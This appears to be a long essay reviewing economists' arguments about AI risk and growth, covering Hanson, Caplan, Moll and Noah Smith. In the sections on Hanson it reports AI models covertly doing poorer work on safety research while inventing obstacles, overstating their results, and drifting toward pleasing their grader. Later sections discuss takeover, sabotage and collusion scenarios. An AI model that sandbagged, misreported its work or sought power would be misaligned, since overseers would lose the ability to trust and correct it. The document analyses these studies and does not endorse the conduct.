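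Some research supports Hanson. One LessWrong reader granted that experts may once have backed Yudkowsky's account of the brain, but said that more recent books, including Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, had shown it to be very wrong. The reader took Henrich's book as fairly strong evidence that humans are unique mainly because of how they pass on knowledge. Hanson had told AI Impacts that evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates would influence him. Shapira did not produce any, but he fairly questioned how much culture can explain, asking how an ape that was merely good at copying physicists could have invented relativity.

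Even if Hanson is right about culture, his theory may be less reassuring about AI than he thinks. He told Shapira that innovation combines invention with diffusion, and that diffusion usually matters more. Shapira pointed out that a large AI system could pass a discovery from one part of itself to another in under a millisecond. If the slow spread of ideas has held back growth, a system that can spread them instantly should grow very fast. This is probably Shapira's best argument, although it covers only ideas. A new drug still needs trials, a better chip still needs factories, and even a new way of training AI needs expensive experiments.

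Hanson also observed that small parts of the world find it hard to grow much faster than the whole, because they depend on trade with everyone else. Shapira answered that this is true among people, but that apes are losing their habitats while the human economy grows. Which view history supports depends on whom we count as part of the economy. The Industrial Revolution fits Hanson's view, since it began in one country and others copied it. The first modern humans were also a small group, but the other human species disappeared, which fits Shapira's view if we count those species.

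In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training AI. Their results fell far short of a recent human method that the models had not been exposed to. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task, even though they had been exposed to the human method.

This result supports Hanson, because a model that cannot match one good human idea, even with a generous budget, is not about to redesign itself in a few days. But the study covers only 2026 models and one kind of research problem, while foom is a claim about what happens after AI becomes better than people at such problems. The study does not show whether the next improvements will come slowly enough for people to keep up.

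### Broad advances and secret ones

Hanson said in 2019 that intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general, just as an industrial economy runs on millions of specific machines and tricks. If so, no single discovery could make an AI better at everything. He therefore thinks advances that are sudden, broad and secret are much rarer than those with only one of these qualities.

Shapira thinks a general ability lies behind the tools. He calls it optimisation power, meaning how well a system can find a plan that achieves whatever goal it has. He expects engineers to increase it quickly once they have identified it, as they did with the speed of transport. Hanson asked why optimisation power was not just another name for our overall capacities. He also pointed out that doubling the speed of transport does not double the economy or make transport much easier to improve again.

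Language models have made one of Hanson's three qualities, breadth, look less rare. The same basic method, training a large network on more text with more computing power, made models better at translation, programming and medical questions at once. But this advance took years, and several companies made it at nearly the same time, so it was neither a single jump nor a secret.

Fast gains, broad gains and secrecy also shouldn't be treated as separate rarities, because one discovery could lead to all three. If one project found a way for AI to improve itself, the gains would presumably be both fast and broad, and a company would have a strong commercial reason to keep the method private for as long as it could. That secrecy would undermine Hanson's expectation that rivals will advance side by side.

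### Agents and their aims

In 2023 Hanson wrote that it "isn't at all obvious" that capable AIs turn into agents. Shapira had replied to an earlier version of this argument on LessWrong that year, saying that a powerful system that does not look like an agent is only a small modification away from being one. If a machine can produce an excellent plan for any goal, its user only needs to let it carry the plan out.

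Hanson hardly contested the point in the debate. When Shapira described an AI that could accept any goal and pursue it, Hanson said, "Assume we've got something with goal generality. Then what?" Companies have since built agents deliberately, because customers will pay for an AI that finishes a job. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) also cites several experiments in which language models behaved consistently with expected utility maximisation, the standard economic account of how a rational agent chooses. Of all Hanson's premises, this one has held up worst, but an agent that carries out a customer's task won't necessarily work against its owners.

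He argued that an AI's goals would not typically change radically as it became more capable, a premise about values that is harder to judge. He has also wondered why people worry so much about such changes. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, he compared the concern to old fears about admitting too many immigrants or letting the young question inherited traditions.

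Those who fear misalignment doubt that developers give AI systems the right goals to begin with, so their argument does not depend on the goals changing later. Developers train a system partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores its answers and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. *An Economy of AI Agents* compares the scoring rule to an incomplete contract, since neither can cover every situation that might arise. The paper concludes that even though AI agents optimise something, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

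In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues tested a language model for a particular wrong goal, pleasing its grader. They took versions of the model from different stages of its training and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training did what the grader wanted more often.

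This weakens Hanson's premise, because a model's aims shifted during training in a direction nobody had asked for. But the shift was gradual and researchers could measure it, which is how Hanson expects such faults to appear. The experiment also left out the training that companies normally use to prevent this. It does not show that a finished product would have the same fault, or that pursuing a high score would lead a system to seize power.

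### Would the owners notice?

Hanson's argument relies heavily on testing. He wrote in Quillette that owners of a profitable and powerful AI would try it in unusual situations and check especially for deception, because the same precautions make sense with people. In a comment under Shapira's 2023 reply, he also accused his critics of circular reasoning, because they use an AI's superintelligence to explain why nobody noticed it becoming superintelligent. Their scenario requires the owners to miss the AI's early growth, when it is not yet much cleverer than they are.

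Another reader answered that superintelligence is not necessary. Developers do not know what a model can do until some time after they train it, and ordinary software is full of faults that nobody catches. Readers cited Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that much of the internet used, which went unnoticed for about two years, and Log4Shell, a flaw in another common component, which went unnoticed for about seven. Hanson replied that companies track their revenue closely and would soon investigate if customers began to leave. But a system planning a takeover would have no reason to annoy customers before it succeeded.

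OpenAI reported a real case in November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had seen the company's GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed less of the work when the task was described as safety research, and it did not disclose that it was doing worse. An earlier model had shown essentially no gap.

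Hanson could fairly cite this as a success, because the owners noticed the problem, designed a test and published an embarrassing result. The model was also not seeking power. Its poorer work was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thought that refusing openly would arguably have been right in many such cases.

Other details fit Hanson's view less well. OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company could not find its exact cause, although the gap grew during reinforcement learning. The comparison worked because OpenAI could mark the answers. In real research nobody has the answers yet, so a model that quietly underperforms might look like one that finds the problem hard. In Epoch AI's study, the models' own write-ups overstated their results, so an owner who relied on them would have thought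 the work had gone better than it had.

The evidence therefore weakens the claim that owners would notice faults promptly, but not that they would notice them eventually. Noticing eventually is good enough if faults start small and grow slowly, but it might not be if a system could become dangerous within weeks. Hanson's confidence in testing thus depends on his confidence that progress will come in small steps.

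### The principal-agent view

Plenty of people expect gradual progress and are still afraid of AI. A critic quoted in the LessWrong post *Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk* made this complaint about Hanson's approach and named Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, as an example. Christiano had described catastrophes that come about without foom. Hanson read this as a claim that AI agents would cheat their human principals on a huge scale because they were so much smarter. He replied that the economic literature on principals and agents does not find the problem worse when agents are smarter. (By Hanson's account, Christiano then said he had not meant an agency problem at all.)

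Economists measure the problem by the agency rent, which is what an agent gets beyond the pay that would otherwise be enough to make it do the job. Suppose that a manager succeeds at a project 90% of the time with effort and 60% of the time without it, and that the effort costs the manager 10. The owner sees only whether the project succeeds, and pays a bonus b if it does. The manager makes the effort if

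0.9b − 10 ≥ 0.6b,

so the bonus has to be at least 33.3. The manager then earns 30 on average for an effort that costs 10, and the rent is 20.

If a more able manager succeeds 99% of the time with effort and still only 60% without it, the necessary bonus falls to 25.6 and the rent to about 15, because success is a better sign of effort. This is Hanson's point. But if the able manager can also succeed 95% of the time without trying, the bonus rises to 250 and the rent to 237.5, and the owner would probably do better to accept some idleness. Ability can make the rent larger or smaller, depending on how much it raises the chance of success without effort.

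Hanson's example was a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs agents to manage the kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child would be worse off, on average, for choosing abler ones. Stuart Armstrong answered him in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*. As Carlier and Davidson report it, Armstrong objected that the economic literature assumes somebody can enforce the contract, and institutions may not be able to do so against advanced AI. The child ruler is an awkward example for Hanson here, because a regent with an army can take more than the agreed pay.

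Suppose the first manager in the example can also try to seize the whole firm, worth 1,000, but gets nothing if the attempt fails. Honest work is worth 20 to the manager after the cost of effort, so the manager stays honest only if the chance of a successful seizure is below 2%. Courts, auditors and police keep the chance that low for nearly all human managers. The question about advanced AI is whether its chance would stay that low too. The usual models of bonuses and effort cannot answer this because they leave out the option of seizure.

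Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the research to see whether it supported Hanson. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, they concluded that its findings do not transfer easily to AI. The models rarely include an agent more intelligent than its principal, and small changes in their assumptions can reverse their results, as in the example above. Models in which the principal doesn't know about something the agent could do would be especially relevant, but they offered little insight. Carlier and Davidson still thought economists could usefully extend the theory, because agency rents are one way AIs might gradually accumulate wealth and influence.

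Hanson maintained that models with imperfectly rational principals and perfectly rational agents exist, and that they do not show huge extra rents. When a reader asked which models he meant, he linked to a Google Scholar search for "principal agent". The reader looked through the five review papers Hanson had cited, searched further, and found no such model. Hanson may be right that the literature contains no evidence that smarter agents are worse, but if economists have hardly studied the question, that is only weak evidence that they aren't.

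The OpenAI case fits the principal-agent view fairly well. The model acted like a familiar kind of employee, one who disapproves of an assignment, does it badly and blames obstacles. OpenAI caught it as an employer might, by comparing its output on similar tasks. Economists can help with problems of this kind. But the evidence doesn't cover the situation that most worries Hanson's critics, in which the agent is strong enough to ignore what its employer thinks.

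Hanson has two further answers to that case. First, he expects competition to restrain powerful AIs. He told Shapira that corporations are already superintelligent compared with any one customer, and "way outclass us" at designing products and advertisements, yet people live with them because rivals and governments keep them in check. Shapira replied that a corporation cannot think better than the people it employs. Second, Hanson expects billions of AIs to watch one another. A reader commenting on the published debate asked why they would, given that tens of millions of people often manage to act together as a country. Many of those AIs would presumably also be copies of a few models, with the same faults.

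Hanson's other answer is law. In Quillette, he warned against enslaving AIs that might resent it. Because AIs are easy to copy, he reasoned, competition would push their wages down to roughly what it costs to run them, so an owner who freed them would give up very little. In 2024 he argued that people and AIs should share the same courts, banks and governments, because AIs with separate institutions would have less to lose by turning on us. Shapira mentioned his grandfather's Jewish family in Poland, whom no legal system protected. Hanson conceded that laws can change suddenly, but still thought shared institutions were the best general strategy for limiting harm between groups. He may be right, but even the best strategy may not be enough when one group is far stronger than all the others.

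### What Hanson would count as a warning

Hanson mostly repeated earlier points in the 2024 debate, but he conceded that our descendants, including AIs, will be "vastly more capable" than we are. He was also "happy to admit" to a lot of uncertainty, but asked why it should translate into a 50% chance that everyone dies within a generation. That is a reasonable question, and Alexander failed to answer a similar one when he proposed 50% as the starting point for any uncertain statement.

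Shapira also asked whether someone extrapolating from trends a million years ago, as Hanson does, could have foreseen that one species of ape would take over the planet. Hanson thought an observer might have predicted faster growth from the first signs of culture, though perhaps not that it would come in steps. In his commentary, Shapira argued that noticing the change might not be enough, because tigers that observed the Industrial Revolution would have had only decades to adapt, and evolution needs hundreds of thousands of years. Hanson had said in the debate that people, unlike other species, have councils to watch for threats and coordinate a response.

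To judge whether to worry, Hanson watches the pace of job automation and the revenue of the companies that supply it. He would look closely if the pace rose well above its trend. He expects any acceleration to take about five years rather than a weekend. Shapira thinks it will be too late to respond by the time the acceleration shows up in the statistics.

Revenue at the leading AI companies has multiplied since the debate, which is part of the sign Hanson proposed, but mass unemployment has not occurred. Employment figures are a poor measure of the danger he disputes, because AI researchers are a tiny fraction of the workforce and AI could take over most of their work without visibly affecting national employment. Studies like Epoch AI's measure that possibility directly. Their results currently support Hanson's view, and such studies would probably give an earlier warning than the figures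 he prefers.

Hanson told AI Impacts that working on AI risk in 2019 was like asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. He advised waiting because people would later know more and have more resources. He also worried that the public would hear so many early alarms that it would ignore a real one. In 2024 he repeated that the time to deal with a technology's problems is when it is concrete enough to test, and said that AI was still "too far away from us" for that.

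Researchers can now run those tests. Højmark and colleagues measured a change in a real model's aims, and OpenAI caught a real model deliberately doing poor work without disclosing it. In 2019 Hanson objected to preparing before anyone had systems to study, so by his own standard the case for waiting is much weaker now. He has lately put much of his effort into other subjects. His George Mason University biography mentions AI risk among his recent topics, but also a focus on the worldwide fall in fertility and on "cultural drift", which he believes is causing it.

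## Bryan Caplan and Benjamin Moll: bets against extinction and explosive growth

Bryan Caplan, who teaches economics at George Mason with Hanson and Cowen, has changed his mind about what AI can do but not about whether it will kill everyone. He bets publicly on both questions, so his views are easy to track.

### Betting on the end of the world

In January 2017, Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 in a bet on whether misaligned AI will end the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). If it doesn't, Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan paid first because nobody would be left to pay or collect after extinction. This way, if Yudkowsky is right, he can spend the money beforehand.

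Caplan made the same kind of bet in April 2026 with Greg Colburn (who usually spells his name Colbourn). He paid Colburn $250 and will get back $500 plus inflation if the world has not ended by the same date. In 2017 Caplan had called Yudkowsky's fear "fanciful". In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) accepted that AI had since developed much faster than most people expected, but still scoffed at the idea that it would cause extinction. He thought the new bet was a better deal for him because he would double his money in under four years.

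These bets are also loans, as the economist Scott Sumner pointed out in a 2017 comment. Caplan described the first one as mainly a bet that interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year after inflation, the rate at which $100 doubles in thirteen years. Colburn is paying a much higher rate, about 20.6% a year.

What we can infer about the borrower's beliefs depends on the interest rate he would pay elsewhere. If Colburn could borrow at 3% above inflation, a promise to pay $500 in 3.7 years would be worth about $448 today. He received $250, so the bet is fair to him only if he thinks there is a 44% chance that he will never have to pay. The same calculation for Yudkowsky gives 27%. But someone who could only borrow elsewhere at more than 20.6% could accept Colburn's terms without fearing AI.

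Yudkowsky asked Caplan to bet that the world would survive partly because Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning. He wrote that proposing the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the odds.

The terms also cover less than existential risk. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface in 2030, even if AI has permanently taken control or extinction comes in 2031. Survival until 2030 would also be fairly weak evidence that there was no danger. A 50% risk still leaves a 50% chance of survival, so surviving should only double the odds that the risk was zero rather than 50%. It would barely count against an estimate of 5%.

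Caplan added that anyone who took the pessimistic view seriously would borrow massively to enjoy their final years. This is close to Cowen's argument about put options, and it works only against people who expect extinction very soon. For someone who puts the risk at 1% a year, the chance of never having to repay is worth about one percentage point of interest, which is little reason to run up huge debts.

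### The economics exam

Caplan's bet on AI's abilities has gone much worse for him. ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D, on his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan (2023) wrote that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and that enthusiasm for AI looked more like mass hysteria than a sensible reaction. He also cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's maxim that nothing is as important as you think it is while you are thinking about it.

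Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, found this reaction surprising. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, he pointed out that ten years earlier computers usually could not give a coherent answer to such a question, let alone a correct one. He offered a bet to Caplan, who had won his previous 24.

Caplan has to give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan marks its answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins $500 if the AI earns an A or A− on at least five of the six. Barnett can appeal to Alex Tabarrok, another George Mason economist, if he thinks the marking is unfair.

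About three months later, GPT-4 took the labour economics exam and scored 73, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan (2023) admitted, "Base rates have clearly failed me". He would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B three years later, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He refused to concede the bet because he still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck.

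Caplan then gave GPT-4 an exam from a course he had never taught before, to rule out the possibility that it had seen the first exam in its training data. GPT-4 got 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class, and Caplan wrote in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023), "This is the real deal." By that summer he had written that Barnett seemed likely to win the bet. Neither appears to have announced a formal settlement, but Caplan no longer holds the opinion that led him to bet.

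Before GPT-4 came out, one of Caplan's readers pointed out a weakness in his reasoning. Someone who predicts that every new technology will disappoint, the reader wrote, will be right at least 95% of the time but will miss every transformative one until it is too obvious to ignore. Caplan now accepts that AI was an exception on exams. He has not changed his view of extinction, and an exam result gives him only limited reason to, because it is evidence that people can build very capable AI but not about what goals such an AI would have or whether people could correct it.

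### Betting on explosive growth

Caplan soon bet against Barnett again, this time on economic growth. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan (2023) agreed to pay if inflation-adjusted world output rises at least 30% above its previous yearly peak in any single year before 2043. He thought that "hundreds of bottlenecks", above all political ones, would prevent this, and asked how output could more than double in a year when it takes a decade to collect building permits. But output needs to rise only 30%, not double, for him to lose. He also relied on the same maxim from Kahneman that had just led him to a wrong prediction about the exam.

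The need for permits is a better reason for doubt than the maxim, because a smarter model does not automatically speed up approval. Caplan considered whether an AI could persuade regulators to approve everything, but dismissed the idea, arguing that there is a limit to how persuasive any being can be.

He later made another bet on AI's economic effects, with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan predicted that AI would be like electricity or the internet and take decades to have its full effect. Karnofsky expects something extreme but does not know whether it will be good or bad, so he wins if world output either quadruples or halves from its 2024 level. Quadrupling over twenty years takes average growth of only 7.2% a year. This bet also covers many disasters that the extinction bets leave out, because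 a catastrophe could halve output and still leave many people alive.

Benjamin Moll, a macroeconomist at the London School of Economics, arranged a much larger bet in August 2026. He and Andrew Ho bet against Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real American GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by the same quarter a year earlier.

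Comparing output with the previous peak excludes recoveries from recessions. If output per person fell from 100 to 90 and rose to 104 a year later, it would have grown 15.6% that year but would be only 4% above its peak. Under another clause, only humans count as part of the population, in case official statistics ever include AIs.

Moll staked $40,000 against MacAskill's $10,000, and Ho staked $200,000 against $50,000 from the other two. Let p be the chance of such a year. MacAskill breaks even when

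p × 40,000 = (1 − p) × 10,000,

so p is 20%. The same method gives the break-even chance in Caplan's two growth bets:

| Bet | Sceptic loses if | Period ends | Stakes, sceptic to opponent | Break-even chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caplan and Barnett | World output rises 30% above its previous peak in a year | End of 2042 | $2,000 to $500 (in 2023 shares) | 20% |
| Caplan and Karnofsky | World output quadruples or halves from its 2024 level | End of 2044 | $5,000 to $1,000 | 16.7% |
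| Moll, MacAskill and others | US output per person rises 15% above its previous peak in a year | End of 2033 | $240,000 to $60,000 | 20% |

If Moll and MacAskill care only about expected dollars, Moll thinks the chance is below 20% and MacAskill thinks it is higher. The 20% is neither man's forecast, and Moll might believe 15% or 0.1%.

Even that depends on what money is worth in each outcome. If a dollar is worth half as much in a booming economy, because everyone is richer, the bet favors MacAskill if the chance of a boom is above 33% and Moll if it is below. But MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, and he might value that money more if AI were advancing very fast.

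Tabarrok, who writes Marginal Revolution with Cowen, is known for calling a bet a tax on bullshit. In his post there, *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he wrote that neither side was bullshitting and that he would side with Moll.

We can't infer from any of this what either side thinks about extinction. AI could produce a 15% boom and remain safe, or it could kill everyone before the boom appeared in the statistics, and MacAskill would not be paid. If governments delayed AI because it was dangerous, Moll would probably win.

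### Why one slow task matters so much

Many growth economists expect moderate gains from AI because most work consists of tasks that all have to be done. Suppose a product takes ten tasks, each needing one hour of a worker's time. If AI makes five of them ten times faster, the product takes 5.5 hours and output per worker rises by 82%. If AI makes them a hundred times faster, the product takes 5.05 hours and output per worker rises by 98%. However good AI gets at those five tasks, output per worker never quite doubles, because people still spend five hours on the other five, which economists call weak links.

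Further gains have to come from automating more tasks. Once AI does nine of the ten at negligible cost, workers can spend all their time on the last one, and output per worker is ten times its original level. If the change takes forty years, output per worker grows by about 6% a year, which is not explosive.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, presents a general version of this model, and he has been working with his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti to measure it. Let θ be the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and σ (sigma) a measure of how easily people can make up for less of one task with more of another. In the ten-task example σ is zero, because nothing can replace a missing task. When σ is below 1 and automation has gone on for a long time, it raises output per worker each year by roughly

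θ/(1 − σ).

If machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks every year, growth is 2% when σ is zero and 4% when σ is 0.5. For 15% growth, machines would have to take over about 13% of the remaining tasks in a single year if σ is zero, or about 7% if σ is 0.5. The model therefore does not rule out a year like the one in Moll's bet, but such a year would require automation several times faster than the pace that produces 2% growth.

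Jones and Tonetti's evidence that σ is below 1 comes from computers. If computing and other inputs could easily replace each other, people would have bought so much more computing as it became cheaper that its share of GDP would have risen steeply. Computers are now everywhere, but their prices fell so fast that information technology still accounts for only about 2–3% of American GDP. Like Cowen, Jones also notes that American growth stayed steady through 150 years of automation. Perhaps each new invention only kept growth from slowing, and AI will do the same for a while.

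He still takes AI seriously. Faster automation would raise growth, and he thinks recent reasoning models make it possible. He also expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### If AI can do every task

The best reply to the weak-links argument is to accept the whole model and consider the case where no human tasks are left. Automating nine tasks out of ten multiplies output per worker by ten, but once the tenth is also automated, output no longer depends on the number of workers.

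Barnett makes a similar argument in the passage Caplan quotes. Raising more workers takes decades, but companies can copy software cheaply and manufacture more chips, so a workforce of AIs could grow very quickly and improve as it grew. Suppose $100 worth of AI systems, robots and factories can produce $60 worth of goods a year without human help. If their owners invest half of that in more machines and $10 worth wears out, the stock grows by 20% a year, and so does output. Extra machines normally become less useful when there are too few people to work with them, but here the machines also supply the labour.

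Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses a much longer history than Jones's 150 years. World output has accelerated greatly over the past ten thousand years. For most of that time, higher output supported more people, who produced more output and more ideas. Open Philanthropy, which published the report, says this cycle broke in the late nineteenth century, when family size in richer countries stopped rising with income. AI that could replace workers would restore the cycle, because output could once again buy more labour.

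New ideas are also becoming harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cites an estimate that the United States must double its research effort every thirteen years just to keep growth constant. This means increasing research effort by 5.5% a year, which is hard for a country that has to train human scientists, but a population of AI researchers could grow much faster. In Jones's model, growth can explode if AI automates every research task.

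This reply weakens the argument from 150 years of steady growth. People did some of the essential work throughout that period, so it is weak evidence about an economy in which they do none. Caplan's point about permits is more of a problem for Barnett, because a law that requires human approval keeps one human task necessary however capable AI becomes. Machines also need energy, land and raw materials, which nobody can copy like software. The reply is therefore a better argument that explosive growth is possible than that it is likely by 2033.

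### What economists forecast

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute and its collaborators asked economists and other groups how AI would affect growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 69 economists: 43 who study growth and technology, 24 who study AI, and two from a list of especially well-known economists. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of invited experts completed it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted the answers by experience and region.

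Respondents read three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI handles almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can finish years of research in months or days.

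On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. Each group's median forecasts of annual American GDP growth were:

| Group | All scenarios, 2025–29 | All scenarios, 2045–49 | Rapid progress, 2025–29 | Rapid progress, 2045–49 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Forecasters with strong records | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
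| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists are more optimistic about growth than the usual official and private forecasts of 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. But even if AI overtakes people at most tasks by 2030, their median forecast is only about one percentage point higher than otherwise. They cite slow adoption, an ageing population, infrastructure and the history of earlier technologies.

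These medians favour Moll, though less decisively than they seem to, because the survey asked about five-year averages. One year of 15% growth and four years of 2% average 4.5%. Assuming rapid progress, the median economist gave growth in 2025–29 a 10% chance of averaging more than 5.5%. A single year of growth high enough to cost Moll $40,000 could therefore fit within the range the economists considered plausible.

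Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about long-run growth less because they differed over how fast AI would improve than because they differed over what very capable AI would do to the economy. Caplan's bets fit this pattern. GPT-4 changed his mind about AI's abilities within months, but he still bet against explosive growth that summer.

Even in the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at only "most" tasks. An economist who believes in weak links can accept that scenario and still forecast 3.5% growth, because the remaining tasks would hold back the rest of the economy. None of the three scenarios describes the economy Barnett and Davidson discuss, in which no such tasks remain.

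## Noah Smith: an economist who became more worried

Unlike Caplan, Noah Smith has become more worried about catastrophe as AI has improved, mainly because of AI agents. He now thinks there is about a 10% chance that somebody will use AI to bring down civilisation. He still doubts that a superintelligence would choose to kill people, which is what Yudkowsky fears most.

### Language models that act

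Smith's 2023 post, *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, quotes a scenario that Yudkowsky had partly sketched. In it, AIs steal money from a bank, trick a laboratory into making a dangerous organism and pay somebody to release it. Smith answered that language models could do almost none of this. But he thought a superintelligence might exterminate us or might prefer to "smoke some weed and play Xbox", and he saw no way to know the probabilities.

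By December 2025, Smith leaned towards thinking that superintelligence would be harmless. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, Smith (2025) wrote that he was not very afraid it would destroy humanity, although "we can't really know" what it would want. He compared the question to ants asking, five million years ago, what humans would one day do to their anthills. That month he debated Liron Shapira, who had debated Hanson the year before. Shapira recalled in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, the transcript of their second debate, that Smith had put the chance of extinction at 0.1%.

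About two months after the December post, Smith explained in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* what he had missed in 2023. He thought he would still have been right if he had written "chatbots" instead of "LLMs". A chatbot is only one way to use a language model, which can also write computer code. Code is a language too, and an easier one to learn because a computer can check whether a program works. A model that writes and runs its own programs can act as well as talk. Smith admitted he probably should have seen this coming, though some of the necessary advances came after his 2023 post.

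Smith defended himself by pointing out that Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario also relied on an AI persuading or bribing a person to help. This defence is only partial, because Yudkowsky's AI also used the internet to place orders with companies, which is the kind of action Smith had ruled out.

Smith doesn't count as a catastrophe a future in which AIs run civilisation and look after a comfortable but mostly useless humanity. He has always expected something to replace us eventually, and finds this future sad but not terrifying. Some people who worry about existential risk would call a permanent loss of human control a catastrophe even if everyone lived well, so their estimates include an outcome that Smith's leave out.

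### Pandemics first, robots last

Smith ranks an engineered pandemic as the greatest danger because he thinks it would be the easiest catastrophe to cause. He imagines a person who wants to kill everyone and has an AI whose safeguards no longer work. The AI designs the pathogens and gets automated laboratories to make them, so the person needs little expertise. Smith expects competition to push laboratories worldwide to remove people from the process, which would leave fewer chances for anyone to notice.

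His main evidence that AI could do the expert's part is a test on practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists with doctorates scored an average of 22.1% in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. By April 2025, AI had matched a top team of virologists on such tests, sooner than forecasters expected. According to Smith and Naam (2026), in *AI biosecurity*, the median expert had predicted this for 2030, and the median forecaster with a strong record had predicted it for 2034.

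A good score on written questions does not show that a model can guide a beginner through laboratory work, or that anyone can design a pathogen that could end civilisation. In *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, Belshaw quotes Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses by computer, rejecting Smith's scenario. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has asked colleagues not to claim confidently that nothing biological could bring down civilisation.

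Smith and Naam reply that experts keep underestimating AI. In October 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao guessed that AI would need until about 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it did so within weeks. Mathematics is a poor guide to how fast AI will master biology, though, because a computer can check a proof, while a new virus has to work in living cells. The virology forecasts are better evidence for Smith and Naam's point.

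People have also told Smith that AI would quickly produce a vaccine. In *Here's how we're all going to die*, Smith (2026) answers that designing a vaccine may take hours but delivering it takes much longer. Governments needed months to distribute Covid vaccines even after companies knew how to make them.

Smith's second danger is starvation. Farm machinery in rich countries runs on software, which he expects AI to write before long. If that software failed, or an AI sabotaged it, he thinks people would begin to starve within weeks, and there might no longer be enough human programmers to repair the software. He cites a randomised trial by Anthropic in which developers learned an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those who had AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz about what they had just done. The trial measured understanding after one short task, so it is weak evidence about whether anyone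 will be able to repair farm software in ten years.

Smith worries less about AI causing starvation than about it causing a pandemic, because several companies make powerful AI. If one system sabotages the tractors, people can ask another to fix them, unless the systems collude or the first one locks everybody out.

Smith puts a robot takeover last. To manage without people, an AI would need to control mines, chip factories, data centres and the factories that make robots. Smith thinks robots are still too crude for this and that AI also needs a longer memory, which leaves some time to prepare. He expects AI to get around any physical safeguards eventually, but argues that by then it will understand that living peacefully with people is a better long-term strategy than genocide.

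### Would a smarter AI be more peaceful?

Smith bases this on the claim that smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful. He writes that he "sort of" expects the same of smarter AI.

Even if he is right about humans, the causes may not apply to AI. Clever people in rich countries often have good jobs to lose and reliable courts to fear. Hanson relies on this kind of restraint, but an AI that controlled the physical world would not have to fear arrest.

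Peace between rich societies is also weak evidence of how a strong group will treat a much weaker one. Smith himself compares a robot takeover to what European settlers did to Native Americans. The settlers came from richer, more technologically advanced societies, and this did not make them peaceful. He hopes that AI will treat us much better than the United States treats Native Americans today, but even today's treatment came only after the conquest.

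He made a related argument in the second debate with Shapira, that new technologies cause disasters at first and people then learn to control them. Industrial societies fought a war that killed more than sixty million people, and they cut down forests and poisoned rivers before they began to protect them. This pattern is encouraging only for a species that survives the early stage.

Smith's claim about the better long-term bet depends on what people can offer. Suppose the land and energy that support one person could instead run machines producing $100 in goods a day, and an AI gains $40 a day from trading with that person. If the AI cares only about output, taking those resources is worth an extra $60 a day to it, minus the cost of a fight, which falls as the AI gets stronger. Trade benefits both sides when neither can take what the other owns. The exchange-economy model on LessWrong ends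 in a massacre because it drops that assumption.

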